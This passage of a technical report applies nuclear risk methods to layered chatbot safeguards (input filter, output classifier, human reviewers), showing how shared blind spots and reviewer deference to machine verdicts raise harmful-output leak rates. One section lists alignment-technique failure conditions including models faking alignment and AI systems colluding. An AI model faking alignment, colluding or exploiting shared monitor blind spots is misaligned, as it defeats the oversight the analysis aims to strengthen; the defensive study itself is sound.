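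On Helm, average agreement was 60%, compared with 33% if the wrong answers were random. On Hugging Face, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Kim and colleagues then estimated how agreement changes with the characteristics of the two models. The table gives these changes in percentage points.

| Characteristic of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same architecture | +7.6 | not measured |
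| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.5 |

The last row is the sum of the separate estimates for each model's accuracy and for the combination. On Helm, accuracy mattered far more than having the same vendor. In a third task, where 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, errors were again correlated, but the effect of a common vendor was too small to distinguish from chance. Replacing a second layer with a more accurate model may therefore lower its miss rate but increase its overlap with the first layer, and the operator has to measure the joint misses to find out which effect is larger.

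These percentages can't go into a leak-rate formula. A layer that answers only "allow" or "block" can miss a harmful case in just one way, so two layers that both miss always agree. But an operator can adapt the method by asking each layer to name the category of harm and checking how often they choose the same wrong category. Very high agreement would be a reason to ask the vendors about their base models. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

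Goel and colleagues used a measure that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. The score is 0 if the models agree as often as independent ones would and 1 if they always agree. The full version also uses the probability that each model assigns to each answer. For yes-or-no verdicts, the measure can be calculated from the counts alone, and for Yang's Haiku and Opus judges it is 0.43, the same as phi.

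One study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. Difficulty may still matter for a given pair, because the comparison addressed only why accurate models are more alike than weak ones. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and a preliminary analysis suggested that a different architecture may not add enough variety.

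Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of the answers from a Llama model from Meta, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). An output classifier that resembles the chatbot it checks could likewise accept mistakes that it would make itself.

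Neither group measured how much training data the models shared, so these studies support overlapping data as a cause only indirectly. If companies train on much the same text, their models should make similar mistakes, and they do. But capable models could also make similar mistakes because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Kim and colleagues say current measures don't account for this possibility. The evidence on vendor and architecture is more direct, since Kim and colleagues included both in their estimates, but it is still correlational.

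Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier and tested them mostly on multiple-choice questions instead of harmful requests. The 2026 results of Hossain and colleagues for language-model judges are consistent with both studies' findings.

### Seven alignment techniques and their shared weaknesses

An operator can also look for shared causes before any test data exist, by listing the conditions under which each safeguard might fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, did this for seven techniques that developers use or propose to make a model itself safe. They considered seven conditions:

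- Developers are unwilling to accept the cost or loss of performance.
- Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Models start pretending to be aligned early in training.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training on a narrow task causes misbehaviour in many areas.
- Checking an answer is about as hard as producing it.
- Safety training generalises in dangerous ways.

The table below counts their verdicts.

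| Technique | How it works | May fail under | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate outputs, and training rewards the better ones | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback | A model does the rating, following written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two models argue before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
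| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1 | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | People split tasks into parts for weaker AIs, then train a stronger AI on the results | 2 | 0 |

The first three techniques are the easiest to add to current models, and they share five weaknesses: capabilities that become extreme or jump suddenly, early pretence, misbehaviour after narrow training, answers that are hard to check, and dangerous generalisation. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these three alone carries a high risk. Debate and representation engineering have only dangerous generalisation in common. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest weaknesses apart from their cost, which may stop developers from adopting them.

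Dung and Mai would often fund research on a technique with unusual weaknesses before a more reliable one that fails under the same conditions as the rest. Littlewood and Miller's formula supports this. If a technique works where the others fail, its failures have a negative covariance with theirs, which keeps the joint miss rate down even if the technique often misses on its own.

A table like this can suggest where to look for a shared cause, but it can't provide a joint miss rate. A mark against a technique means only that it has a non-negligible chance of failing under that condition, which could be 1% or 90%. The conditions are also not equally likely, so counting marks doesn't rank the techniques by safety. Two techniques marked against the same condition might also fail on different cases. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and some of the verdicts are debatable. For example,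 their table has no mark against iterated amplification for early pretence or collusion, but they write that it may be prone to both.

The chatbot's operator could draw up a similar table with F, C and H as the rows and kinds of request, such as ciphers, homework framing and rare languages, as the columns. Unlike Dung and Mai, the operator can run each layer on examples of every kind and replace the marks with measured miss rates. If all the rates in a column are high, the layers may share a blind spot, and the operator can check this by counting the requests in that column that the layers miss together.

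## Adding shared failures to the model and ranking again

The chatbot's values for fractional contribution (FC) and risk achievement worth (RAW) are still based on the assumption that its layers fail independently. Suppose joint tests show that the input filter (F) and the output classifier (C) share a blind spot, perhaps a language that neither can read. The operator can add the blind spot to the fault tree and recalculate the measures. The calculation is still short, but "C fails" and "C is perfect" can now each mean two things, and the choice of meaning changes the results greatly.

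### The blind spot as an extra event

Reactor analysts give each common cause its own event in the fault tree. *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications* (Bäckström, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. The analyst replaces each component's failure with an OR gate, whose inputs are the component's independent failure and every common-cause event that would also disable it.

In the chatbot's tree, K stands for the shared blind spot. F misses a request if it makes a separate error or if the request falls in K, and the same is true of C. The tree then has three minimal cut sets:

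- K
- a separate error by F and a separate error by C
- a separate error by F and a wrong clearance by the human reviewers (H)

K alone is enough to make the system fail, like the power supply in the reactor example, because the reviewers see only the answers that C has flagged.

Suppose K covers 3% of harmful requests. The total miss rates stay at 10% for F and 5% for C, because the tests had already counted the misses in K. Of 1,000 harmful requests, 30 fall in K and get past both layers. Among the other 970, F misses 70 and C misses 20, and these separate errors coincide on 1.4 requests on average. The joint miss rate is therefore 3.14%, compared with 0.5% under independence, and phi is about 0.40.

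F still lets 100 requests through, but C now misses about 31 of the resulting answers instead of 5. It flags the other 69, and the reviewers wrongly clear about 14 of those. The leak rate is

0.0314 + (0.10 − 0.0314) × 0.20 = 0.045, or 4.5%.

This is nearly twice the 2.4% calculated assuming independence, although no layer's own miss rate has changed. A test of C on all harmful cases would still show that it misses 5%.

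The operator can also work backwards from test counts to the size of K. If p and q are the two layers' miss rates,

K = (joint miss rate − p q) / (share of cases that both layers catch).

For the chatbot, the formula gives (0.0314 − 0.005) / 0.881, or 3%. Yang's study included 560 harmful actions, of which the Haiku and Opus judges had 29 misses in common and 471 catches in common. For these judges the formula gives 4.8%, nearly half of each judge's miss rate.

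The formula attributes all the excess overlap to one event that always defeats both layers. In practice, some cases may just be somewhat hard for both. If the reviewers' errors are unrelated to those of F and C, the leak rate is the same either way, because it depends only on the joint miss rate. But the difference does affect any result that separates K from C's other errors.

### Beta factors, alpha factors and unequal layers

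The simplest common-cause model has one parameter, the beta factor, which is the share of each component's failures that come from the common cause. If two identical filters each miss 10% of harmful requests and the beta factor is 0.1, the common cause defeats both filters on 1% of harmful requests. Their separate errors coincide on about another 0.8%, so the joint miss rate is about 1.8%, compared with 1% if the filters failed independently.

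With three or more components, a common cause may defeat only some of them. The alpha-factor model allows for this by asking what share of failure events involves exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. These shares are α₁, α₂ and so on. In a group of m components that each fail with probability Q, the probability of the event that defeats one particular set of k components is

k / (number of ways to choose k − 1 partners from m − 1) × (α_k / α_t) × Q,

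where α_t = α₁ + 2α₂ + … + mα_m.

As an example, suppose that three judges each miss 100 of 1,000 harmful actions. At least one judge misses 200 of the actions, divided as follows:

| Judges that miss the action | Actions | Alpha factor | Probability of each event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one | 120 | 0.6 | 4% for each judge |
| Exactly two | 60 | 0.3 | 2% for each pair |
| All three | 20 | 0.1 | 2% |

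Each judge belongs to two pairs, so its miss rate is 4% + 2 × 2% + 2%, which gives the original 10%.

An operator should be careful about treating all these joint misses as common-cause events. If the three judges each missed 10% of cases independently, about 27 of the 1,000 actions would still get past exactly two of them by chance. Reactor components fail so rarely that such coincidences hardly matter, but they do matter for AI layers with a 10% miss rate. The operator would count them twice by entering the alpha-factor events in the tree and also letting the judges' separate errors coincide.

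Neither model suits F and C, because both assume that the components are alike. K accounts for 30% of F's misses and 60% of C's, so no single beta factor describes the pair. An operator could average the two miss rates and assign each layer 7.5%, with a beta factor of 0.4. That keeps K at 3% but puts the leak rate at 4.1% instead of 4.5%, because it understates F's miss rate.

Bäckström and colleagues recommend the basic parametric model for unequal components. The analyst enters the probability of each common-cause event directly and subtracts it from each component's total. The chatbot example works essentially this way, since K is 3% for both layers and their separate errors differ.

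They also describe a version that skips the subtraction. It overstates the risk, but they expect the effect to be negligible when common-cause events that disable many components dominate the result. The effect isn't negligible in the chatbot, where keeping separate miss rates of 10% for F and 5% for C on top of K would give a leak rate of 5.3%, almost a fifth too high.

A layer may also share different weaknesses with different layers. For example, F and C might have the same base model, and C and the reviewers might follow the same written policy. Standard parametric models put each failure mode in only one group, but an operator with a few layers can add a separate event for each shared weakness.

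Nuclear analysts have also tried to estimate a separate parameter for each cause of failure. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) examines one such approach. Bäckström and colleagues say its use is limited because a major US failure database does not record causes well enough to estimate the parameters. An AI operator may be better placed, since it can rerun the cases the layers missed together and read every one.

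### Two meanings of "C fails"

The operator can calculate C's RAW by switching C off or by looking only at the cases C misses. The two methods give the same value when failures are independent, but very different values when the layers share a blind spot.

If the operator switches C off, F still stops 90% of harmful requests, and the other 10% reach the user. The RAW is therefore 0.10 / 0.0452, or 2.2.

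Now suppose that an outside tester reports a harmful answer that C does not flag, and nobody has yet run the request through F. F misses only 10% of harmful requests in general, but it has probably missed this one. There is a 60% chance that the request falls in K, because K accounts for 3 of the 5 percentage points in C's miss rate. If it does not, F still has a 7.2% chance of missing it through a separate error. The chance of a leak is

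0.60 + 0.40 × 0.072 = 0.629, or 63%.

Dividing by the present leak rate gives a RAW of 13.9, which means that a harmful case that C misses is 13.9 times as likely to leak as an average harmful case. It does not mean that losing C would multiply the leaks by 13.9.

Bäckström and colleagues, who abbreviate common-cause failure as CCF, distinguish the same two calculations and add a third. The three differ in the probability the analyst assigns to K once C has failed.

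| Treatment | Probability of K | Leak rate | RAW of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No CCF: switch C off and leave K alone | 3% | 10% | 2.2 |
| Conditional CCF: assume C has missed the case | 60% | 63% | 13.9 |
| Full CCF: assume K has occurred | 100% | 100% | 22 |

The switch-off value suits decisions about operating without C, such as whether to keep the chatbot running during an outage or how much to spend on a standby classifier. The conditional value is better for deciding how urgently to investigate a reported miss. Bäckström and colleagues suggest the "Full CCF" treatment for removing a whole system, which in the chatbot would mean losing F and C together.

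The choice of meaning also changes the ranking of the layers.

| Layer | RAW if independent | RAW when switched off | RAW given that the layer errs on a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 10 | 5.3 | 10 |
| C | 4.2 | 2.2 | 13.9 |
| H | 4.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

F ranks first when the operator switches layers off, but C ranks first when the operator looks at known errors. As before, switching off the reviewers means that they approve everything. F's switch-off RAW has fallen from 10 to 5.3 because the present leak rate is higher, although switching F off would still let through 24% of harmful requests.

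### What one failure reveals about the other layers

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses conditional probabilities to judge the seriousness of failures that inspectors find at plants. NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) gives the example of a valve that fails because poor control of procedures led someone to set a switch on it incorrectly. Even if the switch on a second valve is set correctly, the same poor control could have left that valve with badly installed packing. The two valves would then fail from the same underlying cause but through different faults.

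The NRC does not reduce its estimate of common-cause risk when the second component passes a test. It models the failures that happened but treats the successes as matters of chance. Otherwise, it would assign zero risk to every event that stopped short of core damage. The report says that plant operators have spent considerable resources trying to show that a failure was isolated, often by testing the other equipment or comparing small parts.

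The monitoring software that Bäckström and colleagues describe is less strict. If a pump fails and its twin then passes a test, the user can record the test, and the program stops raising the probability of a common-cause failure. This is partly because a plant monitor estimates today's risk, for which it is useful to know that the other pump works, while the NRC judges how dangerous a bad practice could have been.

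An AI operator can use both approaches. If F blocks the request that got past C, that request will not leak. But if C failed because its training data contained almost nothing in a certain language, F may still miss other requests in that language. The operator should test F on many requests in that language before concluding that it does not share C's weakness.

The 60% chance applies only to missed cases, not to breakdowns. A language that neither layer can read makes both fail on some requests, while a faulty vendor update might disable both on every request until someone reverses it. The miss rates from ordinary tests don't show how often such updates happen. An operator who buys F and C from one vendor needs to add a separate event for a shared breakdown, with its own probability.

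### Why a log can give the wrong RAW

Borgonovo and Smith (2025), in *Importance Measures from Complex Reliability Simulations*, calculate importance measures from a record of simulated failures. To estimate a component's RAW, they take the system's failure rate in the runs where that component failed and compare it with the rate across all runs. This saves a great deal of computing because the analyst doesn't have to rerun the simulation with each component switched off.

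Borgonovo and Smith tested the method on a system with two parallel lines, each containing a pump and a valve. The exact RAW of every component was 8.84, and 50,000 simulated runs gave estimates between 8.6 and 9.2. However, the components failed independently, so the test could not show what happens when failures share a cause. Borgonovo and Smith leave that to future work.

Applying the same method to the chatbot's test log would give C a RAW of 13.9. That is the right figure for a known miss, but it is more than six times the figure for switching C off. An operator can find the switch-off value by changing C's verdicts in the log but not F's.

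Birnbaum importance has the same problem. When the layers failed independently, C's value was 0.08 whether the operator calculated it as the effect of a change in C's miss rate or as the probability that C decides the outcome. Rausand warns in *System Reliability Theory* that the usual definition, which treats the system's reliability as a function of the components' reliabilities alone, is unusable when components depend on one another. Borgonovo and Smith define the measure the second way, as the probability that the component is critical, and C's value is still 0.08.

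The effect of improving C, however, now depends on which of its errors the operator removes. Suppose better training lowers C's miss rate by one percentage point. If the newly caught cases lie outside K, F already stopped most of them, so the leak rate falls by only 0.06 percentage points. If they lie inside K, F misses all of them, so the leak rate falls by 0.8 points, about 14 times as much.

### Two meanings of "C is perfect"

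FC requires a similar choice about what counts as a "perfect" C. One version makes no separate errors but still misses everything in K. An operator might get close to this by giving C more training examples of the kinds it already handles. With this version, the leak rate would fall from 4.52% to 4.4%, so C's FC would be 0.03.

If C made no separate errors and K did not affect it, C would flag every harmful answer. Only the reviewers' errors would then cause leaks, at a rate of 2%, and C's FC would be 0.56. Almost all of this gain comes from removing K's effect on C, since C's FC would still be 0.52 if it kept making its separate errors.

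| Layer | FC if independent | FC, separate errors only | FC, if the layer also escapes K |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1 | 0.34 | 1 |
| C | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| H | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The reviewers' FC has fallen from 0.79 to 0.30 because two thirds of the leaks are now requests in K, which the reviewers never see. The reviewers still rank well above C if the operator can fix only C's separate errors, but C ranks above them if the operator can build a version of C that doesn't fail on the requests in K.

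An operator who relies on reactor software may get the smaller figure without knowing it. Bäckström and colleagues (2024) note that an analyst could calculate a component's FC by setting only its separate failure to zero, or by setting its common-cause events to zero too. Their program, RiskSpectrum, uses the first method. It would therefore report an FC of 0.03 for C, and an operator might conclude that C was hardly worth improving.

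K has its own importance values. If K disappeared, F and C would treat those requests like any others, and the leak rate would fall to 1.6%, which gives K an FC of 0.65. That is below the original leak rate of 2.4% because F and C would also have lower total miss rates, 7.2% and 2.1%. If every harmful request fell in K, all would leak, so K has a RAW of 22.

This RAW applies if attackers send only requests from the blind spot. The FC measures the benefit of removing the blind spot from both layers, but often the operator needs to repair only one. If K no longer affects C, the leak rate falls to about 2.2%. If K no longer affects F instead, the rate falls to about 1.7%. F is the better layer to repair because any request it catches is blocked, while an answer that C catches goes to reviewers, who wrongly clear one in five.

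### The importance of a group of layers

The original measures apply to a single event in the fault tree, usually the failure of one component, and C is no longer a single event. *On the extension of Importance Measures to complex components* (Dutuit and Rauzy, 2015) addresses this problem. *Calculating importance measures in PSA at different levels* (Duflot, Bérenguer and colleagues) also extends the measures to larger events, such as the failure of a whole system or function.

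As when the layers fail independently, the operator has to change all the group's members at once and recalculate the leak rate. Adding up their separate values can give a result that is too high or too low.

For example, removing F's separate errors has an FC of 0.34, and making the reviewers perfect has an FC of 0.30. These add up to 0.64, but doing both has an FC of only 0.34. Once F makes no separate errors, every remaining leak comes from K, and perfect reviewers can't stop those leaks.

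The opposite happens with C and the reviewers. C has an FC of 0.56 if it escapes K, and the reviewers have an FC of 0.30, for a sum of 0.86. But the pair has an FC of 1, because nothing would leak if C flagged every harmful answer and the reviewers stopped every one. The remaining 0.14 comes from leaks that only both improvements together would prevent.

RAW doesn't add up either.

| Layers switched off | Leak rate | RAW |
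|---|---|---|
| F | 24% | 5.3 |
| C | 10% | 2.2 |
| H | 10% | 2.2 |
| C and H | 10% | 2.2 |
| F and C | 100% | 22 |
| F and H | 100% | 22 |

The leak rates in this table are the same as under independence. The joint RAW of F and C fell from 42 to 22 only because the present leak rate nearly doubled.

*Reliability Importance Measures* (Borgonovo, 2022) lists a measure for such interactions, called joint importance. It is the change in one component's Birnbaum importance as another component goes from never failing to always failing. If F never fails, C has no effect on the leak rate, and if F always fails, switching C from perfect to useless raises the leak rate from 20% to 100%. The joint importance of F and C is therefore 0.8. For C and the reviewers it is −0.1, because C matters most when the reviewers make no mistakes and not at all when they approve everything. Joint importance is positive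 when the layers back each other up and negative when the failure of either one makes the other less effective.

Even the differential importance measure (DIM), which is normally additive, can mislead an operator who assigns K to two layers. If the probability of every event changes by the same small proportion, K accounts for 50% of the change in the leak rate, F's separate errors for 25%, the reviewers' errors for 23% and C's separate errors for 2%. Counting K in both F and C gives F a share of 75% and C a share of 52%, so the three layers' shares total 150%. The correct combined share for F and C is 77%, which counts K once.

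The right treatment of common causes also depends on what the group's members share. Bäckström and colleagues (2026) let users choose a different treatment for each type of group. They see no reason to raise the probability of other common causes when an analyst wants to know the effect of a fire in one room, because the fire is the cause of the failures. An operator can treat a vendor outage the same way, by switching off that vendor's layers and leaving the rest of the tree unchanged.

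### The nuclear guideline's separate test for common causes

The nuclear industry has a standard procedure for using these measures when components share failures. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an American industry association, published it in 2005 as NEI 00-04, a guideline for deciding which plant equipment is significant for safety. The NRC described the process as acceptable in a trial regulatory guide. NEI selects a component as a candidate for the significant category if it meets any of three tests:

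- The Fussell-Vesely importance values of all its failure events, including common-cause events, add up to more than 0.005.
- At least one of its individual failure events has a RAW above 2.
- At least one of its common-cause events has a RAW above 20.

The RAW limit is higher for common-cause events because each one disables at least two components at once, so a limit of 2 would select too many of them. Under the guideline, the analyst should consider whether any component without a common-cause event in the model needs one.

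In the guideline's worked example, the individual failures of valve A have RAW values of at most 1.7, below the limit of 2. But the event in which valves A, B and C all fail to open has a RAW of 54, which makes all three valves candidates. Common-cause events also account for about half of valve A's total Fussell-Vesely importance.

The guideline adds the full value of a common-cause event to every component that shares it. For the chatbot, this would give C a Fussell-Vesely total of about 0.70. The FC for a C unaffected by K is lower, at 0.56, because the reviewers would still wrongly clear some of the newly flagged answers. The total is useful for noticing that C matters, but it overstates the benefit of repairing C alone.

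The limits are no more useful for an AI stack than the older reactor thresholds. All three of the chatbot's layers count as significant under them. K's RAW of 22 is only just above the limit of 20, even though it is the highest RAW possible at a leak rate of 4.5%. At a leak rate above 5%, no common-cause event could reach the limit, however damaging it was. Listing the common-cause events separately and giving each its own RAW is still worth copying.

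The guideline also requires analysts to repeat the ranking with every common-cause probability at the low and high ends of its plausible range. The table shows the results for K, with the total miss rates of F and C held constant.

| Size of K | Leak rate | FC of C, separate errors only | FC of C, if it escapes K | FC of H | RAW of C, switched off | RAW of C, given a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
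| 0% | 2.4% | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 1% | 3.1% | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 3.2 | 8.8 |
| 3% | 4.5% | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 2.2 | 13.9 |
| 5% | 6.0% | 0 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 1.7 | 16.7 |

If a perfect C escapes K, C overtakes the reviewers on FC when K reaches about 1.7%, which brings the joint miss rate of F and C to 2%. A perfect C would still leave the 2% of requests that the reviewers wrongly clear, while perfect reviewers would still leave the joint misses. Perfecting C therefore helps more once the joint miss rate exceeds 2%.

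The operator can compare this threshold with the uncertainty in its own test. If F and C both missed 31 of 1,000 harmful cases, the 95% interval for the joint miss rate would run from about 2.1% to 4.4%. The whole interval lies above 2%, so C would rank first, provided the estimates for F and the reviewers are accurate. With 9 joint misses in 300 cases, the observed rate would be almost the same, but the interval would run from about 1.4% to 5.6%, so the operator could not tell which of the two layers ranked first.

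## Ranking human review when reviewers depend on the machine layers

The last comparison of the output classifier (C) with the human reviewers (H) assumed that the reviewers wrongly clear 20% of harmful answers, whatever the input filter (F) and C have done. In practice, the machines can change that rate in four ways:

- Reviewers see only what the machines send them. Every harmful answer in the chatbot's review queue has already got past F, so the reviewers get few plain cases and many disguised ones.
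- They may see the machines' verdicts. If the screen shows that F rated the request harmless, a reviewer may be readier to clear the answer.
- They tire as flags mount, and after hundreds of false alarms they may stop expecting to find anything.
- Their past decisions may have trained C, which then stops flagging the kinds of answer that they used to clear.

### Dependence levels for human error

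Human reliability analysis, the part of risk assessment that deals with people's mistakes, has a standard correction for related errors. Swain and Guttmann described it in a 1983 handbook for nuclear plants, NUREG/CR-1278, as part of the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). The analyst first estimates N, the chance that a person fails a task considered by itself. If an earlier, related task has failed, the analyst raises N according to one of five levels of dependence.

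| Dependence | Chance of error after an earlier failure | With N = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.20 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 0.24 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 0.31 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 0.60 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 |

All five are versions of one formula, as Yang and Park (2026) show in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*:

chance of error = N + a × (1 − N).

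Here a is the degree of dependence, which is 0 at the lowest level, then 5%, 14.3%, 50% and 100%.

*A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) gives an example of high dependence. One operator works at the control panels while a second is busy directing a colleague by telephone. The second operator mostly relies on the first for the panel work, but Bell and Swain judge that he would still catch about half of the first one's errors. They put the chance that the first operator omits a monitoring task at 2%. With high dependence, the second operator fails to catch the omission 51% of the time, so the task is omitted and left uncorrected about 1% of the time. If the two operators were independent and equally likely to miss the task, the figure would be 0.04%.

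When N is at most 1%, Bell and Swain let analysts round the three middle levels to 5%, 15% and 50%. An AI operator should use the full equations, because with an N of 20%, the rounded values for low and moderate dependence would imply that an earlier failure makes the reviewers more accurate.

The levels have little evidence behind them. Yang and Park point out that the handbook gave no documented basis for them and recommended revising them as data became available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years. Yang and Park estimated *a* for eight pairs of actions by student operators starting up a simulated reactor. Their estimates ranged from 20% to 100%, but each rests on only one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 runs.

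Other specialists worry that analysts apply dependence too often. *Assessing dependency in SPAR-H*, a paper on another method of human reliability analysis, advises analysts not to expect to apply it often. In a newer NRC method, analysts first identify what connects two errors, then model how the first error changes the conditions for the second. An operator can similarly identify how the machine layers affect the reviewers before choosing a level of dependence.

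### The chatbot's ranking with dependent reviewers

Suppose the 20% came from a test on all kinds of harmful answers, and the reviewers' dependence on F is high. Every harmful answer that reaches the reviewers comes from a request F missed, so they wrongly clear 60% of the harmful answers in their queue.

With the shared blind spot, C misses about 31 of the 100 harmful answers that F lets through per 1,000 harmful requests, and flags the other 69. The reviewers now clear 41 of those instead of 14, and the leak rate rises from 4.5% to

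0.0314 + 0.0686 × 0.60 = 0.073, or 7.3%.

| Dependence of H on F | Leak rate | FC of H | FC of C, if free of the blind spot | RAW of C or H, switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4.5% | 0.30 | 0.56 | 2.2 |
| Low | 4.8% | 0.34 | 0.50 | 2.1 |
| Moderate | 5.3% | 0.41 | 0.41 | 1.9 |
| High | 7.3% | 0.57 | 0.17 | 1.4 |
| Complete | 10% | 0.69 | 0 | 1 |

At high dependence, human review again ranks above the classifier (C) on fractional contribution (FC). Perfect reviewers would leave only the 31 leaks that C misses, while a perfect C would leave the 60 answers that the reviewers wrongly clear. The layer that misses more of the requests that get past F therefore ranks higher. C misses 31% of them, and at moderate dependence the reviewers happen to miss the same share, so the two layers tie.

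Risk achievement worth (RAW), by contrast, falls to 1 at complete dependence. The reviewers then clear every harmful answer they receive, so the leak rate would be no higher without C or with reviewers who approved everything. A RAW of 1 could lead an operator to neglect human review, but the FC of 0.69 means that better review would stop more than two thirds of the leaks.

Training C on the reviewers' decisions can hide the problem. Suppose that, after retraining, C stops flagging the kinds of answer behind 10 of the reviewers' 41 errors. The same 73 harmful answers leak, but 10 of them now count as C's misses, and H's FC falls from 0.57 to 0.43. C's FC stays at 0.17, because a perfect C would only send those answers back to reviewers who clear them. An operator who looked only at the new misses might blame C for errors it learned from the reviewers.

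### When reviewers see the machine's verdict

An error rate of 60% is plausible for people who see a wrong verdict. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated scans with the help of AI suggestions. The suggestions were deliberately wrong for 12 of the 40 cases. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

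If we treat the starting figures as the basic error rates, the degree of dependence was about 75% for the inexperienced group and 45% for the very experienced group. High dependence, at 50%, lies between them. The match is rough because rating a scan is a different task from deciding whether to release an answer.

The same paper describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whichever label it had. An operator who wants independent judgements should therefore hide the machine's verdict from reviewers, since hiding only its source may achieve little.

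Other experiments found much smaller effects. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Participants made their own identification before receiving advice. Members of the public switched to wrong AI advice at a rate of 9.0%, and cadets at a rate of 3.9%. Committing to an answer first may have protected them, though the experiment did not isolate that effect. It also did not test whether people overlook a problem because the machine failed to point it out.

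In a randomised trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists reviewed the same cases with and without AI, four weeks apart, and were more accurate with it. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted observations, and 12 observations met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for checking court claims that defendants had not answered. Reviewers who used it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 24% to 34% faster, and there was no sign that they missed more of what they were looking for.

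These results are compatible with Dratsch's. A machine that is usually right improves average accuracy even if people accept some of its errors. But a leak rate depends only on harmful cases, so average accuracy is the wrong measure for it. On every harmful answer in the chatbot's queue, F's verdict is wrong and C's is right, so showing reviewers C's verdict may help them catch harm, while showing them F's can only mislead them.

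### Hard cases, rare cases and long queues

Hiding the verdicts does not make reviewers independent, because the machines still choose the cases. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues tested this with 801 untrained volunteers in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026). Each volunteer judged 12 pairs of faces from one of four commercial algorithms, without seeing the algorithm's decision. Nine pairs showed different people whom the algorithm would wrongly match at one of three levels of strictness, and the other three showed the same person.

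The volunteers caught some of the false matches, but they did worse on those that survived a stricter setting. Their performance also varied with the algorithm, but the study used only nine false matches from each one, chosen to be especially difficult, so these differences are less certain than they might seem given the number of volunteers. For the chatbot's operator, the main finding implies that a stricter F may leave the reviewers with harmful answers that they are also more likely to miss.

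A stricter F also makes harmful answers rarer in the queue. Suppose the chatbot receives a million requests a month, of which 1,000 are harmful, and C wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers. The reviewers then receive about 10,000 harmless answers and 69 harmful ones, so 0.7% of their queue is harmful.

People tend to miss a larger share of positive cases as those cases become rarer. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found this in a field experiment on labelling data for AI that detects rare events. In one of its studies, individuals missed more than half of the positives when these made up 10% of the cases. Pooling more people's judgements didn't help there, because most of them made the same mistake. Similarly, the AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* (2026) checked more when it had information that errors were common.

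There is less evidence on workload. At two minutes per item, reviewing the chatbot's queue would take about 335 hours a month, roughly two full-time jobs. Bell and Swain allow for pressure by raising N before they apply dependence. For experienced operators under moderately high stress, they double N for routine steps and multiply it by five for tasks that involve monitoring and decisions. Those factors suit error rates of about 1%, but multiplying the reviewers' 20% error rate by five would mean that they always fail. The face-matching experiment doesn't show how a long shift affects errors, since most volunteers finished within ten minutes. A company that runs an AI system needs to measure its own reviewers' error rate at the end of a shift.

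Reviewers also can't correct outputs that never reach them. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which examines AI in public services, notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, as well as on their competence. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the effect for a US food-assistance programme. It compared an arrangement in which people reviewed only the cases an AI flagged with one in which they also carried out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases.

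| Change in the simulation | Jurisdictions reaching the error target, flagged cases only | With ordinary review as well |
|---|---|---|
| AI flags 60% of detectable errors instead of 80% | 17 | 25 |
| People correct 60% of flagged errors instead of 80% | 17 | 24 |

When the simulation also included ordinary review, poor human correction did slightly more damage than poor AI detection. Ordinary review could still catch an error that the AI missed, but nothing rechecked a flagged error that the reviewer failed to correct. Likewise, no later layer checks the answers that the chatbot's reviewers clear. The simulation used assumed error rates, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not measure it.

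### The "competence shadow" theory

Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that reading an AI's analysis first can narrow a person's thinking. The theory concerns engineers who look for hazards in a product. In the main example, an engineer working alone finds 85% of the hazards and the AI finds 65%. If the engineer only reviews the AI's list, the model reduces the engineer's ability to find anything else in four steps:

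- The AI's framing leaves 80% of the possible hazards in view.
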